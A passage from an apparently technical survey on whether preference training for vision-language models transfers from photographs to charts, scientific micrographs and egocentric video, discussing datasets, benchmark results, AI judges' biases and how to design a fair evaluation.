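Answer B is better because the one number the user asked for is wrong in A. But A is fluent, detailed and seems to be supported by the plot, so an annotator who doesn't check the axis will probably choose it. The criterion is the same as for a photograph, but the annotator fails to apply it, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour detail.

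A model can make this mistake and still answer some questions correctly. If asked which of two points is higher, it can read the axis as linear and be right, because larger values are further up on both linear and logarithmic scales. Preference pairs built from such questions would teach a model nothing about logarithmic axes, even if every label were correct.

### Pairs built from correctness

If the plotted numbers are available, a program can compare each answer with them. The comparison needs some tolerance, because nobody can read a value as precise as 31.6228 from a plot. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the program would accept anything from 30.0 to 33.2 and reject 55, however well the answer is written.

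MMPR, the large reasoning dataset in which some rejected answers are continuations written without the image, builds preference pairs by correctness when a question has a known answer. A model attempts the question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a final answer (InternVL, 2024). Each pair takes its chosen answer from the attempts with the right final answer and its rejected answer from those with a wrong or unclear one.

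This procedure checks the conclusion but not the reasoning. If a model can answer 40 per cent of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 55 per cent right, and 15 of those 55 points will come from lucky guesses. More than a quarter of the chosen answers would then contain reasoning that does not support the conclusion. Lucky guesses are less likely on questions that require a number.

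The plotting code behind a chart can also be used to build pairs. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) describes Chart2Code, a pipeline for training models to write code that redraws a chart. The pipeline makes flawed versions of the code by changing the data, layout, colours or text, then scores each version on both the code and the image it produces.

### What MPO improved

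InternVL trained its models on MMPR with Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which adds three losses together. Write $u^+$ for $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer, as in DPO, and $u^-$ for the same quantity for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -w_p \log\sigma(u^+ - u^-) \;-\; w_q\big[\log\sigma(u^+ - \delta) + \log\sigma(\delta - u^-)\big] \;+\; w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y^+)$$

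The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second compares each answer's reward separately with a moving average $\delta$ of earlier rewards. The third is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which helps keep that answer from becoming less likely. The weights $w_p$, $w_q$ and $w_g$ set how much each term contributes.

Published InternVL scores cover models with 1 billion to 78 billion parameters, before and after MPO. AI2D consists of school science diagrams. OCRBench, which tests reading text in scenes and documents, is scored out of 1,000 here.

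| Parameters | AI2D | OCRBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 69.0 → 69.4 | 774 → 836 | 47.1 → 53.0 |
| 2 billion | 74.9 → 75.3 | 802 → 842 | 51.1 → 56.4 |
| 4 billion | 81.4 → 82.0 | 820 → 880 | 60.8 → 65.3 |
| 8 billion | 84.6 → 84.5 | 821 → 883 | 64.5 → 68.9 |
| 26 billion | 86.2 → 86.7 | 854 → 907 | 68.0 → 72.2 |
| 38 billion | 87.6 → 88.1 | 841 → 885 | 72.4 → 73.8 |
| 78 billion | 89.1 → 89.3 | 853 → 907 | 70.6 → 76.5 |

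Scores rose consistently on text reading and mathematics, by an average of 54 points out of 1,000 on OCRBench and 4.5 points on MathVista. Diagram scores hardly changed, and scores on MMMU, the college exam test, fell at six of the seven sizes.

The evidence on charts is less favourable. Fu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding*, list ChartQA scores of 84.8 for the eight-billion-parameter model before MPO and 83.8 after it. On DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, the scores are 93.0 and 92.3. The researchers tested the MPO version themselves, so differences in set-up could explain gaps this small. Still, a gain on one text-reading test evidently doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

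InternVL's comparison also has no version trained only to imitate MMPR's chosen answers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from contrasting them with rejected ones. The gains don't show transfer from photographs either, because MMPR also includes other kinds of images.

Rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a model reads charts better. In *SimpleOCR* (2026), a model's ChartQA score barely changed after reinforcement learning with GRPO, going from 79.8 to 79.5 per cent. Training with each question drawn into its image, so that the model had to read it there, raised the score to 81.6 per cent.

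### Editing the chart

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, built preference pairs in which the chart changes along with the answer. They started with 10,000 synthetic charts and had GPT-5 edit the plotting code just enough to change the correct answer to a question. For example, shortening bar A might make B the taller bar. The correct answer for the edited chart then serves as the rejected answer for the original.

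The ChartCF method uses DPO with two kinds of comparison. The first pairs the same chart with two different answers. The second pairs the same answer with an original chart and an edited one, and trains the model to give that answer a higher probability when it sees the original. Medical researchers had to cover part of a scan with noise or search for a matching case, but chart researchers can use plotting code to produce exactly the image they need.

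The same technique could address the logarithmic axis. A developer could draw two charts with a point halfway between the 10 and 100 marks. The right answer would be 31.6 on a logarithmic scale and 55 on a linear one, so a model that ignored the scale could not rank the answers correctly for both charts.

Bao and colleagues compared ChartCF with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CharXiv has 2,323 charts from scientific papers, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). Its descriptive questions are about what a chart shows, and its reasoning questions require further steps.

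| Training | CharXiv, descriptive | CharXiv, reasoning | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 41.2% | 83.0% |
| SFT, 4,000 original charts | 72.6% | 39.2% | 84.8% |
| SFT, the same charts and their edited versions | 71.5% | 39.4% | 85.2% |
| SFT, 300,000 questions | 74.2% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| ChartCF, all 10,000 pairs | 73.1% | 43.2% | 84.9% |
| ChartCF, 4,000 selected pairs | 75.1% | 44.4% | 87.0% |

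All three SFT runs lowered the reasoning score, while both ChartCF runs raised it. The third and last rows use the same 8,000 charts and answers, so comparing them tests preference training much better than a comparison without an SFT control would. The result supports method transfer, because it comes from applying DPO to chart pairs. But in the comparison of nine methods on medical questions, preference training had no average advantage over SFT.

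The result with 4,000 pairs is probably somewhat inflated, since Bao and colleagues chose that number after comparing several on CharXiv. With all 10,000 pairs, the advantage remains in reasoning but disappears on ChartQA. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, the reasoning score rose from 43.1 to 46.5 per cent, but the ChartQA score stayed about level.

The choice of training pairs strongly affected the results. Training on the half of the pairs with the most similar charts raised the overall CharXiv score only from 61.4 to 61.8 per cent, while training on the other half raised it to 69.3. Bao and colleagues consider the very subtle edits too noisy to learn from. The frozen encoder may be part of the reason, if it doesn't capture such small differences. Unrelated changes to the charts also lowered the score with 10,000 pairs, from 67.1 to 64.6 per cent.

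ChartCF needs the code that drew the chart, which a scanned figure doesn't provide and a micrograph never had.

The strongest general models score well above these small ones. Bao and colleagues measured 69.1 per cent for GPT-5 and 68.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on CharXiv's reasoning questions, and both scored at least 90 per cent on the descriptive ones. Chartography, a harder benchmark listed alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, tests newer models on specialised graphics such as survival curves, contour maps and Bode plots, which use logarithmic axes. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 71.6 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 71 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.3.

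### Small judges that agree with large ones

A program can check a number, but it can't judge which of two chart explanations is more useful. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 small open AI models, with two to nine billion parameters, could. The models compared answers to about 1,100 chart questions, and captions for about 1,200 charts. Some captions described how the chart was constructed, and others described its trends. Two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, provided the reference verdicts.

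The table gives the judges' agreement with these verdicts, averaged over the three tasks. Length bias measures how strongly a judge's wrong choices were associated with longer answers, and order bias measures how often swapping the two answers changed the judge's choice. In a separate test, the judge had to pick the answer that followed detailed instructions.

| Judge | Agreement | Length bias | Order bias | Instruction test |
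|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 78.6% | 76.4 | 39.6 | 45.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 70.7% | 24.5 | 35.9 | 54.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.8% | 21.5 | 35.8 | 87.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 56.6% | 69.8 | 59.6 | 49.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 51.5% | 37.4 | 45.5 | 54.5% |

LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed most with the reference judges, but it also had the strongest bias towards long answers. That bias is a problem for the bacteria plot, where the longer answer contains the 55. If the reference judges also favoured long answers, the shared bias would have raised LLaVA-Critic-7B's agreement score. The model also belongs to the same model family as one of the reference judges.

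ChartGemma, a model specialised in charts, scored zero because it didn't produce verdicts in the required format and the scoring counted unreadable output as wrong. Its score shows that training on chart questions doesn't guarantee a usable judge, but it is little evidence of how well the model reads charts.

The human check can't establish whether the reference verdicts were right. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers and captions from 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81 points on average and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. Laskar and colleagues interpret this as close agreement, but two people who each picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would differ by only 0.89 on average. The study therefore shows that some small judges can reproduce the verdicts of larger ones, but not whether judges of either size would detect a misread axis.

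### A good caption depends on the paper

Captions are harder to check than numbers, because a caption can be accurate and still miss the point of the figure. *S1-MMAlign* (2026), a large collection of scientific figures and text, contrasts scientific figures with photographs, for which "a cat sitting on a mat" is a complete description. *SciCap* (2021), an early dataset of figures from research papers, raises a related problem with synthetic captions that only report which line has the highest value, whereas authors usually direct readers to whatever matters for their argument.

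Outsiders find it difficult to reproduce the captions that authors write for their own figures. For *SciCap+* (2023), people wrote captions for 100 figures, either from the figure alone or with the paragraphs that mention it. With the full information, a captioning model matched the authors' wording better than the people did. The researchers concluded that captions are highly subjective and require knowledge of the field. Overlap with the authors' wording is as doubtful a measure of quality here as it is for medical reports.

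Human feedback measures caption quality more directly. In *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions* (2023), PhD students ranked six captions for each figure, and undergraduates rated whether each caption was helpful. Each full ranking yields 15 preference pairs. The figures came from computer science papers, so the students were judging material close to their own subject. *Enhancing Scientific Figure Captioning Through Cross-modal Learning* (2024) describes FigCaps-HF, which uses human feedback to train captioning models.

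These rankings may not apply to other papers or readers. A specialist may want the main result, while an undergraduate may need an explanation of the axes. *LaMP-Cap* (2025) addresses part of this problem by giving the model other figures from the same paper, with their captions, as a guide to what the paper's authors would write. Its source collection has 476,389 figures from 231,675 papers. The authors' captions give a model examples to imitate, but they don't show which of two captions a reader would prefer.

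### Whether a micrograph supports a hypothesis

Suppose a drug breaks up the mitochondria in a cell, the structures that supply it with energy. One possible explanation, from Burgess and colleagues, is that the drug upsets the cell's calcium balance, which activates a protein called DRP1. A micrograph can show the broken mitochondria, and a program could check their number or size against measurements. But the image doesn't show the calcium balance, and another cause could produce the same picture, so an expert has to judge which explanation best fits the image, the experiment and what is already known.

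MicroVQA tests whether a model can interpret micrographs, explain a result or propose the next experiment. Twelve biology experts wrote its 1,042 questions, some of which ask whether an apparent feature is real or due to a weak signal. The best model scored 53 per cent in March 2025, before current models were released. Experts who examined the models' reasoning found that perception errors were the most common, followed by gaps in knowledge and then overgeneralisation.

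For the first version of the test, a language model turned the experts' answers into multiple-choice questions by adding wrong options. GPT-4o answered 93 per cent of them correctly without seeing the images, because general knowledge of biology ruled out many of the wrong options and others were vague. Burgess and colleagues had to build a second system that rewrote the questions to remove such clues. If rejected answers in preference pairs were written like the original wrong options, they would probably be just as easy to spot without the image, as POVID's were.

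Experts have also made tests for drawn figures. Graduate researchers annotated the figures in SciFigBench, which *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) uses to study the limitations of vision-language models. But a test set is not a substitute for preference data. If developers turned MicroVQA's right and wrong options into preference pairs, they could no longer use it to test a model trained on those pairs.

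The biomedical questions in VLFeedback may include some micrographs, but GPT-4V, not scientists, judged the answers. Collecting scientists' choices would take a lot of their time. Experts spent 30 to 40 minutes writing each MicroVQA question, or roughly 520 to 690 hours for the whole set. Choosing between two answers should be quicker than writing a question, but an expert would still need to know how the sample was prepared and what the experiment was meant to test.

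## What changes when the images are egocentric?

People usually take a photograph to show something, so they point the camera at it and hold still. A worn camera records whatever is in front of someone who is busy doing something else. The person asking about the recording is also the one wearing the camera, and often wants to know what to do next rather than what the scene looks like.

Preference training on egocentric video has improved one assistant's timing, though people did not clearly prefer the result. There appears to be no large public dataset in which people compared answers about such video. None of the experiments below started from preference pairs built on photographs, so they can't show whether such pairs help with egocentric images.

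### What a worn camera records

*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes four main difficulties. Every turn of the camera wearer's head moves the whole picture and can blur it. The hands often hide the object they are working on, and other objects leave the narrow field of view when the wearer looks away. The relevant object may be small and surrounded by clutter, and telling "take" from "put" can depend on a brief moment of contact. Recordings last for minutes or hours, while standard video models work with clips of a few seconds.

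Models recognise the objects in egocentric video better than the actions. In one test the survey describes, a model has to pick the right caption from alternatives that differ by a single noun or verb. LaViLa, which was trained on first-person video, scored 74 per cent on nouns and 47 per cent on verbs. Preference pairs built on photographs may give models little training on verbs, since few of the corrections in RLHF-V concerned actions.

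The length of egocentric video is a separate problem. EgoSchema contains questions about three-minute clips, and a person typically needs to watch about 100 seconds to be sure of an answer. The first large models scored below 33 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for people and 20 per cent for guessing. Reinforcement learning that contrasted correctly ordered frames with shuffled ones later raised a small model's score from 20 to 50 per cent, so model size was not the only limit.

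### "Did I turn off the stove?"

Suppose someone with camera glasses asks this question on the bus to work, and an assistant could give either of two answers:

| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "The kitchen has white cupboards, a wooden table and a gas stove with four burners. A blue kettle stands next to the sink." |
| B | "You turned the burner off at 8:14. The stove was last in view at 8:16, still off. I can't tell what has happened since." |

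Both answers may be accurate, but A is useless to the wearer. An annotator who sees only a still picture of the kitchen and has to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, as in LLaVA-RLHF, would have to choose A, because nothing in the picture supports a statement about 8:14. Even given the whole recording, a reward model that had learned from photographs to favour detail might choose A.

For a photograph, the reward was $r(I,x,y)$. Write $V_{\le t}$ for everything the camera has recorded up to time $t$, and $g$ for the wearer's goal. The reward then becomes

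$$r(V_{\le t},\, x,\, g,\, y)$$

where the answer $y$ can also be silence, and there may be no question $x$ at all.

The same question can call for different answers depending on the person's goal. The person on the bus wants to decide whether to go back. Someone about to wipe the stove may want to know whether it is still hot, and needs to hear how long the burner has been off.

Memory matters because the evidence for an answer may be a two-second glimpse from an hour earlier. Annotators who see only the last minute of video, which shows a bus, can't check what answer B says about the stove. They should also give B credit for distinguishing between the stove's state when it was last seen and its state now.

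As for timing, a reminder at the front door would have been better than any answer on the bus. Annotators therefore need to compare speaking with staying silent at a particular moment. Kim (2026), in *EgoVoice*, a study of spoken assistants for camera glasses, measures whether an instruction ends before the wearer acts:

$$\text{time left} = (t_{\text{action}} - t_{\text{start}}) - d$$

Here $t_{\text{start}}$ is when the assistant starts speaking, $t_{\text{action}}$ is when the wearer acts and $d$ is how long the speech lasts. The length of an answer can determine whether it helps at all. A three-second reminder that starts four seconds before the wearer shuts the door ends with one second to spare, but a ten-second description started at the same time ends six seconds too late, however accurate it is.

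Finally, a worn camera also records people who aren't using the assistant. If a flatmate turned off the burner while talking to a doctor on the phone, the wearer needs to know about the burner but not the call. Annotators who reward detail would teach the assistant to report both. Kim also warns that continuous recording may capture bystanders without their consent.

### The closest datasets

Two datasets contain video from camera glasses. *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded six people who lived together for a week. *Ego-EXTRA* (Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues, 2025) recorded trainees while experts in another room watched their video and guided them. *EgoSelf* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used EgoLife's questions to test an assistant that learns its user's habits.

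Two other resources concern artificial agents. *EMMOE* (2025) presents EMMOE-100, a set of household tasks that people completed by controlling a simulated robot. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests AI judges on the individual steps of agents' tasks.

| Resource | First-person images? | Do the labels compare answers? | Size or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLife | Yes, about 300 hours | No, 3,000 multiple-choice questions | Two-thirds need evidence from over two hours earlier |
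| EgoSelf | Yes, from EgoLife | No, the model predicts the wearer's next interaction | State of the art on EgoLife's questions when published |
| Ego-EXTRA | Yes, 50 hours | No, 15,000 questions with one right and four wrong answers | Four models scored 29% to 41%, where guessing gives 20% |
| EMMOE-100 | Simulated robot, no worn camera | Yes, in a part made for DPO | 100 tasks |
| Agent-RewardBench | Partly: games, driving and virtual homes, no worn camera | Yes, 1,136 pairs | Best judge averaged 61.6% |

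EgoSelf comes closest to learning personal preferences, but what people usually do isn't always what they want. A model trained to predict the wearer's next action could learn that the wearer tends to leave without checking the stove, whereas a preference label would favour a reminder to check it.

One question with four wrong answers gives four preference pairs, so Ego-EXTRA's material could produce about 60,000 pairs. These would teach a model which answer is right, but not how much to say, which depends on the wearer. When experts could talk freely to trainees, they spoke 82 per cent of the words. When trainees already knew the surroundings and experts mostly waited for questions, the experts' share fell to 61 per cent. The instructions to the experts explain much of this difference, but a label that suits a beginner could still be wrong for someone who has done the job before.

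Agent-RewardBench does compare answers, and 492 of its pairs concern agents in physical or simulated surroundings. On these, the judges did better at perception than at planning or safety:

| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 68.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.6% | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 58.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 72.7% | 49.6% | 45.1% |

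Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score is more than three standard errors below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it tended to choose the wrong answer. Its perception score suggests that poor vision was not the main cause. But Men and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that small models found difficult, which can push scores below chance. All of these judges also date from 2024.

AI judges can also give scores that are too high. *Ego2Act* (2026) tested a judge of AI-generated first-person videos against human ratings. The judge matched people better than the alternatives did, but its scores were 15.4 points too high on average. The excess was 24.1 points for physical realism and 8.1 for task completion. A video generator trained on these scores could be penalised too little for impossible movements and, to a lesser extent, for unfinished tasks.

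### Preference training on when to speak

Kim's study is the clearest case of preference training on video from worn cameras. It uses HoloAssist, which contains recordings of instructors guiding people through physical tasks. The starting model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, receives video and sound and decides every second whether to speak. Kim first trained it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate the instructors.

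For the preference stage, the model produced ten versions of its behaviour for each one-minute stretch of video. A program compared the timing of the remarks in each version with the instructor's. A remark counted as a match if it began no more than 2.5 seconds before the instructor's or 1.5 seconds after it. The best version became the chosen answer, and one of the three worst became the rejected answer. This gave 5,335 pairs without anyone comparing two answers.

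| Training | Timing (F1) | Similarity to the instructor's words | AI judge's overall rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.519 | 1.41 |
| SFT | 0.274 | 0.684 | 2.23 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.324 | 0.649 | 2.18 |

DPO improved the timing, which the labels measured, but moved the content further from the instructor's. When people compared the two trained assistants, 36 per cent preferred the DPO version, 33 per cent preferred the SFT version and the rest had no preference. The experiment supports method transfer only in the narrow sense that DPO worked on egocentric pairs, and it did not include a model given more SFT instead of DPO.

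The labels also mark only the instructor's timing as correct, although another moment might have been just as good. Adding content similarity to the criterion lowered the timing score to 0.248, below that of SFT alone.

A good timing score does not prove that a model uses the video. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested a timer that receives no video. It reports a mistake 25 seconds into every step of a task and confirms at 30 seconds that the step is complete. On Ego-MC-Bench, a test of step-by-step guidance, the timer reached an F1 score of 0.373 for spotting mistakes, one of the benchmark's two main scores. No published model had exceeded 0.27. The timer would still be a terrible assistant, because it confirmed no step at the right time.

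Chen's remedy resembles the matched X-rays and edited charts used in other preference methods. It pairs a finished step with an unfinished one from the same recording, each seen the same number of seconds after it began, so elapsed time can't distinguish them. After training on such contrasts, a small model ranked the finished step higher in 90 to 92 per cent of test pairs, up from 66 per cent before training. The training was SFT on "yes" and "no" answers, but the same moments could supply preference pairs, with "That step is done" as the chosen answer for the finished step and the rejected answer for the unfinished one.

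Chen did not test the timer on Kim's benchmark. Instructors may also speak at fairly regular points in a task, so some of the gain from DPO could come from learning when they usually speak.

### Questions from blind users

Egocentric assistants could help blind and low-vision people, who can't check an answer by looking. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from EgoBlind, a collection of 1,329 videos from blind and low-vision people, with 5,311 questions that blind and low-vision users verified. Many of EgoBlind's reference answers left out details that a blind person needs in order to act, such as where an object is relative to them.

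An AI model scored each reference answer on six criteria: direction, distance, absence of hallucination, sufficiency, conciseness, and safety and usefulness for action. Another model rewrote the weaker answers, and four reviewers checked the results against the videos. The criteria draw on earlier research into blind people's preferences, but the new dataset contains improved answers to imitate and no rejected answers. None of the criteria covers the privacy of bystanders.

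After SFT on these answers, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and an automatic evaluator marked each as correct ($C = 1$) or wrong ($C = 0$) and rated its quality $S$ from 0 to 5. The reward was

$$R = 2C + \frac{S}{5}$$

A correct answer scores at least 2 and a wrong one at most 1, so a wrong answer always scores lower, however good its style. VLFeedback weights helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics equally, which doesn't guarantee this.

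The table shows results on 1,091 test questions for InternVL2.5-8B, the best of three models:

| Training | Correct | Quality, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 2.91 |
| SFT on the original answers | 55.6% | 2.92 |
| SFT on the rewritten answers | 62.9% | 3.07 |
| The same, with instructions suited to the type of question | 66.1% | 3.19 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.0% | 3.29 |

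Most of the gain came from imitating better answers. Reinforcement learning added 0.9 points, or ten questions, which could easily be chance. The benefit of rewriting is probably somewhat inflated, because the evaluator also used rewritten answers as its references.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading for some answers. On questions about using tools and appliances, the untrained model scored 75 per cent and the final model 62 per cent. Li and colleagues explain that untrained models sometimes listed several guesses, such as pressing a button and pulling a handle, and got credit because one was right. A blind person at a door would not want a list of guesses. The percentages also suggest that the tools and appliances category had only 61 questions, so the gap is eight answers.

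Wrong directions are a serious fault in answers meant to guide blind and low-vision people. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) gives an example in which a user wants to enter the first building on the left. The original answer includes "Turn right slightly in the 9 o'clock direction", although nine o'clock is to the left. A revised format separates the layout of the scene, the obstacles and the steps to take.

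In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind participants compared two assistants. They preferred Audo-Sight's guidance in 62 per cent of responses and GPT-5's in 15 per cent. Their comments also pointed to differences in taste, such as when an assistant should describe colours. Eight people are too few to train a reward model, but the larger datasets lack this kind of label.

### From everyday life to surgery

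Most egocentric benchmarks show daily activities such as cooking and housework. *EgoCross* (2025) tests models on four less familiar domains: surgery, industrial assembly, extreme sports and video from cameras on animals. Some of the surgical video comes from a camera on an instrument inside the patient, so it is both egocentric and medical.

Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The First EgoCross Challenge at EgoVis 2026*, report the results of a competition on its 957 four-option questions. The baseline was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small general model:

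| Model | Surgery | Industry | Extreme sports | Animals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.4% | 34.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| After SFT on 80 examples | 47.7% | 35.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% | 46.1% |
| Winning entry | 65.7% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 77.1% | 67.0% |

The winning entry used the same small model, with the 80-example SFT version for two of the domains. Most of its gain came from preparing the video and wording the instructions differently for each domain. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore came from how the model was used, rather than from a lack of ability. Some of the gain may not carry over to new questions, because the teams made more than 1,500 submissions to the same test. The winning method did not compare preferred and rejected answers at any stage.

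### What ordinary question-answering tests can show

The shortage of egocentric data is specific to comparisons between answers. *EgoAVU* (Seth, Mei and colleagues, 2026) built three million training examples about the sights and sounds in egocentric video, but these provide answers to imitate. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) collected about 94,000 human judgements between pairs of answers, but the 489 videos they cover are ordinary web videos. The photograph datasets do not supply egocentric comparisons either, since even VLFeedback contains almost nothing egocentric.

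Without such comparisons, developers have to rely mainly on tests with known answers. A low score is informative, because a model that can't find the last sighting of the stove can't give answer B. A high score reveals less about preferences, because two answers that contain the right fact get the same mark even when one is too long or mentions the flatmate's phone call. Multiple-choice questions also supply the wording, so they don't test how much a model says or whether it speaks at the right time.

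An average score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose the wearer forgets to turn off the stove on one day in 50, and a test asks every day whether the stove is off. A model that always answers "yes" is right 98 per cent of the time, but wrong every time the stove has been left on.

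## What evaluation would justify a claim of generalisation?

Preference pairs built on photographs generalise to X-rays if a model trained on them answers questions about X-rays better than both its starting model and a copy of that starting model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The gain must be larger than chance could explain, depend on the images and hold in more than one hospital. Testing all this is feasible but needs many more expert-graded cases than researchers usually collect.

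### One base model, four kinds of pairs

The experiment starts with one base model and four equally large sets of preference pairs, about photographs, medical images, scientific images and egocentric images. The researchers then

1. train four copies of the model with DPO, each on a different set;
2. train four more copies with SFT on the chosen answers from the same sets;
3. test all eight copies and the base model on new cases from all four domains.

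The resulting 36 scores cover both data transfer and method transfer. Judge transfer needs a reward model trained on the same pairs:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Photograph pairs improve answers about medical images (data transfer) | Photograph DPO against the base model and against photograph SFT, on medical images |
| DPO works when the pairs are medical (method transfer) | Medical DPO against medical SFT, on medical images |
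| A reward model trained on photographs can rank medical answers (judge transfer) | The reward model's choices against experts' choices, on medical images |

The SFT copies are essential because DPO has shown little or no average advantage over SFT on medical questions. Comparing the two methods at only one point in training could also mislead. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared them on equal amounts of data and found that SFT learned faster when the test required the same answer format as the training data, while DPO did better when the format was different. The gap between the methods grew as training continued. That experiment changed the answer format, not the kind of image.

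Each method also needs its own settings. Kim and colleagues tuned SFT and DPO separately and chose a learning rate 20 times as large for SFT as for DPO. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and a shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage. They tuned both on medical questions, which was reasonable for medical training. In a test of transfer, however, researchers should tune models trained on photographs using only photographs, because choosing settings by their results on X-rays would let medical data influence the outcome.

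The four sets of pairs should also come from the same process. In an experiment on summaries, Karouzos and colleagues had one large model write the preferred summaries for both Reddit posts and news articles. A smaller model trained on the Reddit pairs won 62.9 per cent of comparisons on news, and one trained on the news pairs won 78.5 per cent. Since the same model wrote the preferred summaries, the 15.6-point difference can be attributed to the domain. If doctors labelled the medical pairs and GPT-4V labelled the photographs, a difference in results could not be attributed to the domain in this way.

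The evaluation would also benefit from a second set of photograph pairs, built differently and used only for testing. Li, Wen and colleagues found that reward models can lose more than 20 points when they move between preference datasets that all consist mainly of general images. If a model trained on photograph pairs does as badly on the second photograph set as on X-rays, the change to medical images is probably not the main problem.

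Finally, training involves chance, so the researchers should repeat every run at least three times with different random starting conditions. That makes 24 runs.

### The transfer ratio

A single number can express how much of the benefit of preference training carries over. Write $D_{s \to t}$ for the score on domain $t$ after DPO on pairs from domain $s$, and $S_{s \to t}$ for the score after SFT on the same chosen answers. The transfer ratio from photographs to medical images is

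$$T = \frac{D_{\text{photo} \to \text{med}} - S_{\text{photo} \to \text{med}}}{D_{\text{med} \to \text{med}} - S_{\text{med} \to \text{med}}}$$

Suppose the four models get these scores on medical questions:

| Training pairs | SFT | DPO | Gain from comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 51 | 52 | 1 |
| Medical images | 54 | 58 | 4 |

Then $T = 1/4$, so comparisons between answers about photographs gave a quarter of the benefit of medical comparisons. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses a related measure, the Transferability Index, for models trained on mathematics. The index is positive if the improvement carried over to other tasks and negative if performance on those tasks fell. Some models had positive values and others had negative ones.

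The transfer ratio can mislead when reported without the scores behind it. It leaves out the base model's score, so if that had been 53, photograph DPO would have made the model's medical answers worse and $T$ would still be 0.25. $T$ would also be 0.25 if DPO scored lower than SFT in both rows, by 1 point and 4 points.

The ratio is also unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If medical DPO scored 54.1 instead of 58, $T$ would be $1/0.1 = 10$. If it scored 53.9, $T$ would be −10. A difference of 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, would make very strong transfer look like severe harm. This is likely to happen in practice because DPO's advantage over SFT in medicine has been small. Researchers should therefore always report both gains with their margins of error, and calculate the ratio only when the gain from target-domain pairs is clearly above zero.

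### What to measure, and who should judge

The scores can come from three levels of measurement, which support different claims:

| Level | Medical images | Scientific images | Egocentric images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's agreement with experts | Radiologists' choices between two reports | Scientists' choices between two explanations of a micrograph | Wearers' choices between two reminders |
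| Quality of answers as rated by experts | Severe errors in a report | Misread values and unsupported conclusions | Wrong directions and badly timed remarks |
| Results in use | Errors left in the report that the radiologist signs, and the time it took | Whether the scientist chooses a useful next experiment | Whether the wearer goes back to turn off the stove |

A gain at one level does not guarantee a gain at the next. For example, a model might write better draft reports, but radiologists who trust them too much might overlook the remaining errors.

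The people who label the answers should be those who normally interpret the images or act on the answers. That means radiologists for X-rays, pathologists for tissue slides and, for micrographs, scientists who have used the instrument. For egocentric video, it means the wearers, including blind users if the assistant is meant for them.

Three people should label each case independently, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They should first mark whether each answer is correct, then choose the one they prefer, with "both wrong" and "can't tell" among the options. Asking these questions separately lets researchers distinguish disagreements about what the image shows from disagreements about what makes a good answer.

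A majority vote hides disagreement, because it treats a split of two to one like a unanimous verdict. Researchers should publish the individual votes, the share of unanimous cases and a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two experts each find severe errors in 90 per cent of answers. By chance they would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of cases. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only $0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. The number of cases also matters. Kim and colleagues' two reviewers reached a kappa of about 0.9 after a session to align their standards, but on only 30 answers.

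An automatic judge could save much of this work, but researchers have to check it against experts in the same domain and on the same task. Karouzos and colleagues compared their judge with people on 60 questions from each of two advice forums. With 60 questions, an agreement rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points. They also didn't check the judge's verdicts on summaries, which produced some of the study's largest effects.

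Random errors by a judge mainly make differences look smaller. If experts prefer one model's answers in 60 per cent of cases and the judge picks the experts' choice 80 per cent of the time, it will prefer that model in

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

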